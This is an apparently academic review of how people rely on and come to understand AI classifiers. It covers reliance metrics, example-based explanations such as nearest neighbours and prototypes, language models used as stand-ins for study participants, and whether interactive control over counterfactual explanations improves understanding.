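Self-ratings could especially underestimate how much users learn from exploratory interfaces. Deslauriers and colleagues, cited by Schuff and colleagues, found that students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. The students seem to have taken the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly. Users who have to work out a classifier's behaviour for themselves might make the same mistake.

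### Measuring reliance with three answers

Most studies of appropriate reliance record a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether someone who agrees with the AI has followed it or would have said the same anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. They define two rates:

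relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their own correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Low AI reliance means underreliance, and low self-reliance means overreliance. Here is an invented example of 100 cases with two possible labels.

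| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60 percent, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40 percent. The AI's advice corrected 12 of the person's mistakes and caused 12 new ones, so the final answers are right in 70 cases, the same number the person or the AI would have got right alone.

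The final answers also match 62 of the 70 correct pieces of advice, or 89 percent. In 50 of those cases the person already had the right answer, so the high match rate is weak evidence of good use of the AI.

The two rates have to be read together. This person switched to the AI's answer in 60 percent of the disagreements where it was right and in 60 percent of those where it was wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, divides the first percentage by the second. The result here is 1, which means the person showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. But a high ratio can mislead, because someone who follows 2 percent of correct advice and 1 percent of wrong advice gets a ratio of 2 while ignoring 98 percent of the correct advice.

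Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They received advice from a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier. The classifier was 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. One group saw only the classifier's label, and the other also saw highlights on the words that influenced it.

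| | Label only | Label and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlights made people more willing to accept correct advice, though the result was only just statistically significant. The small fall in self-reliance could easily be due to chance. Trust hardly differed between the groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

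With only the label, people switched to the classifier's answer in 29.6 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 28.1 percent of those where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the resulting self-reliance of 71.9 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this is doubtful because people mostly kept their own answer whether the classifier was right or wrong. With highlights, they switched in 38.9 and 30.5 percent of these cases respectively, which suggests a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong.

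Both rates also leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. These cases may be the most dangerous in practice, because there is no disagreement to prompt the person to check again.

### What an ideal decision-maker could have done

The usual measures count following wrong advice as overreliance, even if the AI is right nine times in ten and following it was sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same input, the same first answer and the same AI advice. This decision-maker knows how reliable each answer is in that kind of case and chooses the one more likely to be right.

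Suppose that 20 of the 40 informative disagreements in the invented example involve dark pictures, and the AI is right on 16 of them. The other 20 involve bright pictures, and the person is right on 16. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on dark pictures and their own judgement on bright ones. They would get 32 of these right, plus the 50 cases where both were right, so the benchmark is 82 percent. The baseline is the better of two scores, one from always following the AI and one from always ignoring it, and here both are 70 percent. Combining the two judgements could therefore add 12 percentage points, but the person in the example gained none.

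The real person followed the AI in 24 of the 40 disagreements, while the ideal one would have done so in 20. If the ideal decision-maker had to follow the AI 24 times, they would choose all 20 dark pictures and 4 bright ones, and could expect to score 79.6 percent. This splits the missing 12 points into two parts:

- reliance loss, from following the AI too often: 82 − 79.6 = 2.4 points
- discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases: 79.6 − 70 = 9.6 points

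Warning this person to trust the AI less would therefore recover at most 2.4 points. To gain the rest, they would need to know that the AI is better on dark pictures, and an accurate mental model could include that knowledge.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

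The benchmark can also show that an experiment is unsuitable. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly improve on always following it. No interface could therefore have made combining human and AI judgments much better than following the AI alone.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. With only one example of each, the ideal decision-maker can seem to know in advance whether the person or the AI will be right, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues used this generous version of the benchmark for their main results, then checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases.

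A guard who responds to an alert has usually seen the AI's label before the picture, so asking for an answer before showing the label makes the task less realistic. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to estimate whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the AI's estimate and those who saw it from the start. But when Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that the baseline and benchmark differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean that people used the AI equally well.

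### Why the measures disagree

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Ten counted every final answer that matched wrong advice as overreliance, another ten used Schemmer's approach, and two looked at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. In the invented example, the final answer matched wrong advice in 22 of 30 cases, so the first method gives an overreliance rate of 73 percent, while Schemmer's gives 60 percent for the same person. Seven of the reviewed experiments used a simulated AI, and 20 recruited people who were not experts in the task.

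A combined score can also hide where an improvement came from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7 percent of cases) than without them (40.0 percent), so they had not become better at catching the AI's errors.

Ratings are an even less direct measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Following the AI more often isn't necessarily appropriate. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people could prefer and trust an interface that led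 to worse performance.

Satisfaction can similarly mislead, because a clear, pleasant display may be just as convincing when the label is wrong. Predicting the AI's output is closer to the real task but still a proxy, because a radiologist who can predict every label a classifier will give still has to decide which labels are correct.

### Replacing participants with AI models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers are testing whether AI models can stand in for the participants. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They checked whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people had. They did not expect the scores to match, since scores that are all too high by the same amount still give the correct order.

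This works only if the model is wrong by a similar amount for each explanation. In one of the human studies, people learned about blood alcohol levels and then took a test. They scored 63.6 percent after seeing counterfactual explanations, 61.4 percent after seeing causal ones and 59.0 percent in the control group. If a model scored 10 points higher than people did with counterfactual explanations and 13 points higher with causal ones, it would get 73.6 and 74.4 percent, and causal explanations would wrongly rank first.

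Kenny and colleagues found that the models' rankings generally agreed with people's, especially for models from OpenAI and Qwen. But three explanations can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match perfectly one time in six and correlate positively half the time. One of the studies asked 70 healthcare professionals to improve a classifier by editing its training data. Rankings from 12 of the 14 models correlated positively with the professionals', but the agreement was clearly above zero for only five. Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI models alongside tests with people.

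CoXAM is also a kind of stand-in. Across 12 experimental conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for forward simulation and 0.72 for counterfactual simulation. However, the researchers had fitted it to the same participants' answers, so these correlations don't show that it could predict how people would do with a new interface.

Exploratory interfaces are particularly hard to test with models standing in for people. In the healthcare study, each model received a record of all its earlier attempts, so it didn't have to remember them. The researchers also told each model to make five attempts, so the results can't show whether people would choose to explore. In Schuff and colleagues' study, a fifth of the people who could type their own sentences into the interface never did.

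## Do comparison cases help people predict a classifier?

People should find it easier to predict a classifier's label for an image if they can see other images that the classifier treats as similar. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Won't you see my neighbor?* with a classifier that sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball".

A neural network turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, used those numbers to choose a label. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the researchers chose harder photographs for the experiment. The 149 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. In each block, half the photographs were about baseball, and the classifier labelled 14 correctly. For each photograph, participants gave their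 own label, predicted the classifier's, rated their confidence in the prediction, and then saw the classifier's label.

In the first block, everyone saw only the photograph. In the other two, one group also saw that photograph's four nearest neighbours in a row underneath.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | Photograph only | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First block (no neighbours for either group) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
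| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The difference in the third block is too large to be plausibly due to chance. But someone who labelled every photograph correctly and assumed that the classifier did too would have scored 14 in each block. A person's score is 14, plus the errors they foresee, minus the correct labels they mistake for errors. So in the last block, people who weren't shown neighbours predicted more errors that didn't happen than errors that did, and people who were shown neighbours foresaw only slightly more errors than they wrongly predicted.

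Practice alone seems to do little to help people predict a classifier. In a 2019 experiment by Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, people did not get better at predicting an image classifier over several trials. In the 2022 study, the group without neighbours improved at first but then got worse again. This wasn't because the third block was harder, since the researchers varied the order of the last two blocks. Participants may have had too little to learn from, since the classifier got only 18 of the 60 photographs wrong.

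People who saw neighbours predicted the classifier better than people who didn't when most of the four neighbours belonged to the category it chose, and worse when few did. Suppose three of the four neighbours of a cricket photograph show baseball. A participant who goes with the majority will predict that the classifier labels the photograph "baseball". That prediction is right if the classifier makes this error, but wrong if it correctly chooses "not baseball".

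Going with the majority is a reasonable strategy, because a classifier often gives similar images the same label. The researchers chose photographs whose neighbours often came from the other category, so neighbours would probably mislead people less often in ordinary use. People would also learn less from them, since the neighbours would usually match what people already thought. Another weakness is that the neighbours came from a flat t-SNE map, which introduces distortions, and not from all 4,096 numbers.

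### What the neighbours did to people's own judgement

The neighbours made people worse at recognising baseball. In the first block, before seeing any neighbours, one group correctly labelled 98.9 percent of the photographs themselves. Their accuracy was 92.4 percent in the second block and 93.4 percent in the third, while the group that never saw neighbours stayed at about 98 percent. For one photograph, 99 percent of the people without neighbours gave the correct label, compared with 56 percent of those with them. According to the published abstract of *Won't you see my neighbor?*, the neighbours did the most harm when they included images from the wrong category. Glasgow and colleagues say that these people had become "mechanomorphized", meaning that they had begun to see the photograph as the machine did.

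In the third block, seeing the neighbours led people to make 1.5 more correct predictions out of 20, but about one fewer correct label of their own. That may be worthwhile for someone studying the classifier. It is less so for someone deciding whether to accept its label, because their own view of the image often exposes the error. At Kenwood, for example, a row of real guns under the picture might have made the bag of Doritos look more like a gun.

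People shown neighbours were slightly less confident in their predictions than people without them (an average of 4.75 out of 7, compared with 4.89), although their predictions were better. They also wrote more about the classifier and less about the bats and uniforms in the photograph. One less successful participant wrote that only their confusion had changed during the experiment. A more successful one decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves.

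### Does it matter how the images are arranged?

Glasgow's participants saw four neighbours at a time, but many interfaces show hundreds of images on a map. *Does the Layout Really Matter?* (Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues, 2021) tested whether grouping similar images on the map helps people judge a classifier's accuracy. The study analysed the answers of 72 people from Mechanical Turk, who saw 400 images at once, of either clothing or animals. The colour of each image's border showed the predicted label, and participants estimated the percentage of labels that were correct. The nine layouts ranged from tight groups to an almost random arrangement.

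The layout had little or no effect on the estimates or on how long people took. People could tell better classifiers from worse ones, but they underestimated the accuracy of the best ones by 11 percentage points for clothing and 16 for animals. Those who spent longer looking made smaller errors.

Each layout had only eight participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result still makes sense, because a person can estimate overall accuracy by checking a sample of images from any part of the map. Grossmann and colleagues suspect that many participants zoomed in on one region and counted mistakes there. Grouping could matter more to someone who wants to know which kinds of image the classifier gets wrong, but the study didn't test this.

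### Examples mostly help people predict correct labels

The baseball study reports only total scores, so it doesn't show whether neighbours helped people foresee errors or stopped them from expecting too many. Other experiments distinguish these two effects.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) asked 631 people to predict which of two labels a ResNet-50 image network would give a photograph. The network was wrong in two-thirds of the cases, and participants received no feedback. Without help, people mostly predicted the label they would have chosen themselves. Their predictions were correct 85 percent of the time when the network was right, but only 33 percent when it was wrong.

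Some participants also saw four examples, two from each category. The researchers selected some of these at random and others by a method called Bayesian Teaching, which treats choosing examples as a teacher's problem:

probability of choosing a set of examples ∝ probability that a learner who sees them will give the classifier's label

A modified copy of the network served as the learner. If the network mistakes a barn for a flagpole, the method looks for two barns and two flagpoles that would lead the learner to make the same error.

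Overall, seeing examples made no clear difference to people's predictions. Examples chosen by the method led to better predictions than random ones when the network was right, but not when it was wrong. The latter result is surprising, because the method used the network's answer to choose examples that pointed to it. A person who sees a barn may not expect the network to label it "flagpole", even when the examples beside it show flagpoles.

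Heat maps had the opposite effect. They helped people predict the network's errors, perhaps by showing that it was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but made them worse at predicting its correct labels. People who had both heat maps and well-chosen examples predicted 44 percent of the errors and 79 percent of the correct labels, compared with 33 and 85 percent with no help. The examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the network labelled correctly, such as similar breeds of terrier, and may have helped by teaching people what the breeds look like.

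*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of example for a system that answers questions about pictures. The system picks from 3,129 possible answers, so it is in effect a classifier with that many labels. People on Mechanical Turk saw its answer to a question about one picture, then predicted whether it would answer the same question correctly for a new picture. Before predicting, most groups saw two more examples.

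| Examples shown | Correct predictions when the system was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Random pictures and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Same question, other real pictures with different answers | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |
| Same picture, edited where people look | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Same picture, edited where the system looks | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |

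Software made the edited pictures by erasing part of an image and filling the gap with plausible background. It produced two versions of each picture, one without a part that received a lot of attention and one without a part that received little.

Real pictures had the highest average because they helped people predict correct answers, but they didn't help people predict errors. Only the edits based on where people look when they answer the question clearly helped with errors.

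One of the paper's illustrations suggests why. The system correctly labels a picture of a tennis game "tennis" and a real picture of a baseball game "baseball". But when the software erases the racket from the tennis picture, the system labels it "baseball" too. The real baseball picture is consistent with both the guess that the system recognises sports and the guess that it looks for a racket, while the edited picture is evidence against the first guess.

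The groups may not have faced equally hard cases. The system was wrong in 36 percent of the cases that the real-picture group judged, compared with 47 percent for the group with no examples. Small differences between the averages, such as 63.8 versus 64.9 percent, are therefore weak evidence that one kind of example is better.

### When a neighbour makes an error look right

A comparison case can also make people more willing to accept a classifier's mistake. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 people in total, who rated whether a neural network had labelled handwritten digits correctly, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some saw the three training images closest to the digit according to the features the network relied on, while the others saw three unrelated digits.

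| Average rating of wrong labels | Unrelated digits | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (165 people) | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Second experiment (184 people) | 1.24 | 1.40 |

The neighbours had no clear effect on ratings of correct labels or on trust in the system. In an earlier experiment by the same group, neighbours also made errors seem more correct.

In one case, the network labelled a 6 as a 0, and the neighbours were 0s that looked like 6s. These neighbours explain the error well because they show what caused it. But they also look like evidence for the label, since the digit resembles some 0s. The effect was small, and people still knew that the labels were wrong, as one would expect of adults who read digits every day. Some may also have given a higher rating because they found the mistake understandable, without thinking the label was right.

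Comparison cases can more easily mislead people who don't know the categories. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people without special expertise judged whether ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50, had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the network's confidence score, and some also saw the three nearest training images from the category it had chosen. For everyday objects and animals, people who saw the training images were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for those who saw only the score. For dog breeds, seeing the training images reduced accuracy from 61.7 to 57.2 percent. About two-thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, so rejecting every label would have been more accurate on dogs than either group was.

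The difference between objects and dogs makes sense if people check the label by looking for a mismatch. Most people can see the error if the network labels a toaster as a hen, but if it mistakes a Border terrier for a Norwich terrier, three Norwich terriers beside it will probably look like confirmation.

The software takes every neighbour from the category the network predicted, so it will usually find a close match even if the label is wrong. Suppose it finds one for 95 percent of correct labels and 90 percent of wrong ones. Seeing a close match should then multiply the odds that the label is right by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If people become much more confident than that, their extra confidence is unwarranted.

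Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, found a similar tension among 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a neural network tries to guess what it is. When the network failed, people who saw examples from the category they had been trying to draw felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Examples from rival categories did not always improve people's impressions, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations. If so, they may have taught people more. But these results concern how people felt about the system, and don't show whether they could predict its next guess.

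### Choosing cases that could count against the label

A comparison case is more useful if it would look different from the input when the label is wrong. One way to achieve this is to show typical members of the predicted category instead of the cases closest to the input. Ford and Keane tried this in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), using digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their 98 English-speaking participants were unlikely to know.

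Their method first makes a prototype of each digit by taking the median value of every pixel across all the training images of that digit. It also finds the regions that matter most to the network's predictions. It then scores each training image of the predicted digit:

loss = sum, over the important regions, of (image − prototype)²

The three images with the lowest loss appear beside the one in question. For example, if the network mistakes a 6 for a 0, ordinary neighbours might be untidy 0s with a tail. This method would show neat ovals instead, making the tail on the 6 stand out.

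Participants saw 36 labels, half of them wrong.

| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements of the network's labels | 65% | 70% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more sceptical of wrong labels but not of correct ones. They did not change how much people trusted the system or how helpful people found the examples. The formula doesn't include the image being classified, so the display is rather like a reference card for the predicted digit. People may have learned what Kannada digits look like without learning much about the network.

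Interfaces can also show alternatives to the predicted label. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a system that identifies 200 species of bird and is right 88.6 percent of the time. Sixty non-experts each judged 30 of its labels, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw five similar images of the predicted species, while the other saw one image of each of the five species the system ranked as most likely. If the system labelled a bird a Caspian tern, for example, the second group could also see other terns that looked much like it.

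| | Predicted species only | Five likeliest species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| All judgements correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

The second group was better at telling errors from correct labels. Their rejection rate was 29 percentage points higher for errors than for correct labels, compared with 13 points for the first group. Both groups saw five images, so the benefit came from which images they saw.

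Marking which parts of the images to compare may also help. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), about 700 people judged labels for everyday objects and birds. Some saw neighbours with up to five pairs of matching patches marked, so they could compare one bird's head with another's. They found errors more accurately than people who saw unmarked neighbours or any of the other displays.

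Comparison cases therefore seem to help people judge a label when a wrong one would visibly conflict with a typical member of the category, a close rival or an edited copy of the same image. Close matches from the predicted category mostly persuade people to accept the label, especially when they don't know the categories well. But in the bird and Kannada experiments, people judged only whether a label was right. Someone could do well by learning about birds or digits and still be unable to predict how the classifier would label the next image.

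Even informative cases can make decisions worse if errors are rare. In the bird experiment, about half the labels were wrong, but in ordinary use only 11.4 percent would be. If people accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, they would be right 83 percent of the time with images of the predicted species and 76 percent with images of all five. They would do better by accepting every label, since 88.6 percent would be correct. Showing all five species would be worthwhile only if missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct label.

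That matters for more accurate classifiers. Even the 2025 experiment used a small digit-reading network, and a current system might make far fewer mistakes on the same birds. If a classifier were right 98 percent of the time and people still behaved the same way, missing an error would have to be about 20 times as harmful as rejecting a correct label for the trade-off to be worthwhile. People might become less suspicious as errors became rarer, which would reduce the harm, but they might then miss more of the remaining errors.

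## Does control over the exploration help, or only the extra information?

In the experiments with birds and Kannada digits, the researchers chose the comparison cases. Many interfaces let users choose them instead, and some studies find that people understand a classifier better this way than from a fixed explanation. But an interactive interface usually also gives users more information. Someone who can edit a loan application might see the classifier's labels for fifty versions of it, while someone with a static page sees one. If the first person predicts the classifier's labels better, the reason could be the control or the 49 extra labels. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* that many earlier comparisons have this confound.

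How serious the problem is depends on what users control. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies of interactive explanations and sorted the techniques into three groups. Selective techniques let users choose what to look at, for example by filtering a list of features. Mutable techniques let them change something, such as an input, and dialogic techniques let them ask questions.

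A long enough static page could show everything that a filter reveals, but not every case that a user might create by changing inputs. A conversation also adds information through its answers. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) found that people understood a classifier's explanations better after conversations about them, but the conversations could also have given them new facts.

Across the 48 studies, interactive explanations seemed more useful to people and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but took longer. The findings conflicted on whether interaction increases mental effort or makes people overconfident.

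### Better understanding, or only more satisfaction?

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the clearest results in favour of interaction. In August 2018, 199 people on Mechanical Turk studied a simple linear model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four labels, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The researchers trained the model on 100 applicants they had invented using a university's published statistics. Two of the researchers had labelled these applicants by hand.

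A control group saw only a list of the 15 attributes the model used. Two groups could browse fixed applicants and see their labels, and two others could edit an applicant and watch the label change. In each pair, one group also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

Everyone then answered 12 questions. In some, they predicted the label of a new applicant, and in others they chose the change that would most improve an applicant's chances. For three questions, the researchers hid the names of the attributes involved, because people could otherwise guess, for example, that better grades help. The averages below are derived from the paper's regression results.

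| What participants had | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable applicant | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Editable applicant and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Overall, people who could edit answered about two more questions correctly than people who couldn't. They also rated their own understanding half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Trust in the model was about the same in all five groups.

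The gain is large, but it has at least three possible causes, including control and extra information. The fixed version without the bar chart had only 20 applicants, each with 15 attributes. Two of those applicants would almost never differ in just one attribute, so users couldn't tell from the labels what a single attribute did. An editor gives users that comparison each time they change an attribute. The bar chart gave people no control, but it still added about one correct answer.

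The third is time, because the groups that spent longer also scored higher. Cheng and colleagues describe this time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests that people had the interface open during the quiz. If so, someone with the editor could enter the applicant from a question and read off the label, as with the slider in the LAPEX study.

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues found no such gain in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (2022). They tested four versions of a car insurance website on 80 people without expertise in insurance or AI. The model estimated a price instead of choosing a label, and every version showed how much each of the customer's details raised or lowered it. Two versions also let people explore by rearranging the details and opening examples of how the price would change if one detail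 were different.

Exploration made people more satisfied but didn't clearly improve their understanding. Background information about insurance and the model also raised satisfaction, and its effect on understanding was close to statistically significant. Combining the two brought no further benefit. The exploratory versions also contained extra examples, which should have given them an advantage. But their users had much less freedom than Cheng's, so this result doesn't directly contradict hers.

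A later experiment by Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), reported in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, changed the amount of information more obviously. It compared an interface that showed one counterfactual for a loan application with one that showed several. The researchers worried that several would confuse people, so they added features for comparing the counterfactuals. People who saw several understood the classifier better and were more satisfied. Seeing several, whether or not the user chose them, can correct the one-sided impression that a single counterfactual gave in the earlier loan example.

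Kölmel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Suffian and colleagues, in which people who could give feedback on counterfactuals did better on understanding, satisfaction and trust than people who couldn't. If the feedback changed which counterfactuals appeared, the two groups again saw different information.

### Equal information, different control

Kölmel and colleagues tried to vary users' control over the exploration while keeping the information equivalent, which they call informational parity. Their laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe involved 64 students of technical subjects, nearly half of them in computer science. The researchers call the students non-experts because most knew little or nothing about methods for explaining AI, though many knew something about AI itself.

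The classifier was a random forest that gave one of two labels to artificial cases with five features, called A to E. Because the cases had no real-world setting, such as loans or health, participants couldn't rely on what they already believed. A, B and C influenced the label, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it.

Participants had 30 minutes to work this out from ten cases, all of which had the same label. They could select a case, press a button and get ten counterfactuals, with a dash for every feature that hadn't changed. Everyone could do this as often as they liked. To find the counterfactuals, the software looked for changed cases with the lowest value of:

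loss = (0 if the label changes, 100 if it doesn't) + sum, over the features, of weight × size of change ÷ range of the feature

The weights determine which features the software tends to change. Suppose that raising A by 10 would change the label, and so would raising B by 4. A runs from 0 to 100 and B from 0 to 20, so with equal weights of 1 the weighted sizes of these changes are 0.10 and 0.20, and the software makes the smaller change, to A. If the weight on A rises to 3, the weighted size of its change becomes 0.30, and the software changes B instead.

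The three groups differed in who set the weights:

- In the fixed group, all the weights stayed equal.
- In the randomised group, the software chose new weights each time and had a 15 percent chance of excluding each feature from the changes. Participants could see these settings but not alter them.
- In the user-controlled group, participants set the weights with sliders and could exclude features themselves.

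Afterwards, participants said which features influenced the label, predicted the labels of three new cases, and twice chose the change most likely to reverse a label. Someone who guessed throughout would average about 4.7 out of a maximum of 10, if each of the five features counted as a yes-or-no question.

| Average | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
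| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Test scores and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups. The researchers had expected the randomised group to understand the classifier best, since it would see varied counterfactuals without having to work the sliders. People who controlled the weights were the most frustrated and reported the most mental demand.

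People in the fixed group felt they understood the classifier best, but they didn't score clearly higher than the others. Kölmel and colleagues suggest they may have overrated their understanding, an illusion of explanatory depth. The people with sliders may instead have underrated theirs because of the extra effort, like the students in active classes. The scores can't show which group judged itself more accurately.

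Control did change participants' behaviour. Those with sliders excluded features in 33 percent of the available settings, about twice the rate in the randomised group. The researchers interpret this as a way to simplify the task. It could also have been good experimental practice, because excluding every feature except A tests whether A alone can change the label. The researchers did not ask participants to think aloud, so either explanation is possible.

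Some of the frustration may have come from these particular sliders. The paper first says that a higher setting makes a feature less likely to change, but its technical section implies the reverse, because the highest setting gives a weight close to zero, which barely penalizes changes to the feature. If participants had learned the wrong version, the sliders would have seemed to work backwards.

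### What the null result can exclude

With 21 or 22 people in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or 1.4 points on the test.

A confidence interval is more useful, because it gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. It follows from the averages and standard deviations in the paper:

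- The user-controlled group scored 0.30 points lower than the fixed group.
- Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.54, so the standard error of the difference is 1.54 × √(1/22 + 1/21) ≈ 0.47.
- The 95 percent interval is −0.30 ± 2 × 0.47, or from about −1.2 to +0.6.

User control could therefore have done anything from lowering scores by more than a point to raising them by about half a point. A benefit as large as the one in Cheng and colleagues' study looks unlikely, because their gain of two questions out of 12 would be about 1.7 points on a ten-point test. The two studies used different tests and participants, though, so the comparison is rough. A smaller benefit remains possible. The upper end of the interval is about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.35 that Bisra found for self-explanation over a ready-made explanation.

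The information wasn't quite equal either. All three groups could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked, but the paper's averages imply that people in the fixed group generated roughly 30 sets each, compared with more than 70 in the other groups. The fixed group's sets also always used the same weights, so they were probably less varied. The fairest test of control therefore compares the user-controlled and randomised groups, whose scores differed by 0.24 points, with an interval from about −1.2 to +0.7. Even these two groups saw results from different settings, because the software chose the settings for one group and people in the other chose their own. To separate control from information completely, researchers would have to replay one person's choices and results to somebody else.

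The fixed group's high score suggests that control could do little to help in this task. With equal weights, the software should leave D and E unchanged, because changing them adds to the loss without helping to change the label. Participants could therefore find the irrelevant features by looking for columns full of dashes. Weights close to zero could even make this harder, because changes to D or E would then add almost nothing to the loss and might remain in the results. Users could have more reason to choose their own comparisons if the classifier's important features were harder to spot.

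The experiment's main limitation is that it didn't compare exploration with a single static explanation, since every group could pick cases and generate new counterfactuals. The sliders only steered the search for counterfactuals, so participants couldn't test a prediction by entering their own case and seeing its label, as the loan officer did in the earlier example. The result is evidence against adding sliders to an interface that already lets people explore, at least for a classifier this simple.

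### What people do with control over pictures

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, looked more closely at how people use such controls. In video calls of about 90 minutes, they interviewed 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. Participants tried mock-up explanations for a model that identifies birds. Some were heat maps, some listed the importance of features such as wings, and some marked image regions that resembled parts of the training images.

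Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones. The first had a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation. The second named the part of the bird under the cursor, or showed where a listed part was. The third let people edit the bird with six menus, for example to turn a red wing blue, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

The two simpler controls were popular. Half of the participants said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the labels. One said the labels added information without making it feel like more. Both controls are selective in Bertrand's sense because they change what the user sees but not the underlying explanation.

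Participants had more mixed views of the editor. Twenty found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used it to work out what a confusing static explanation meant. But 12 found it overwhelming, and 11 struggled to tell which edit had caused which effect. Six menus with two options each produce 64 possible birds, and participants had about two minutes with each explanation, so trying every bird would have left less than two seconds for each.

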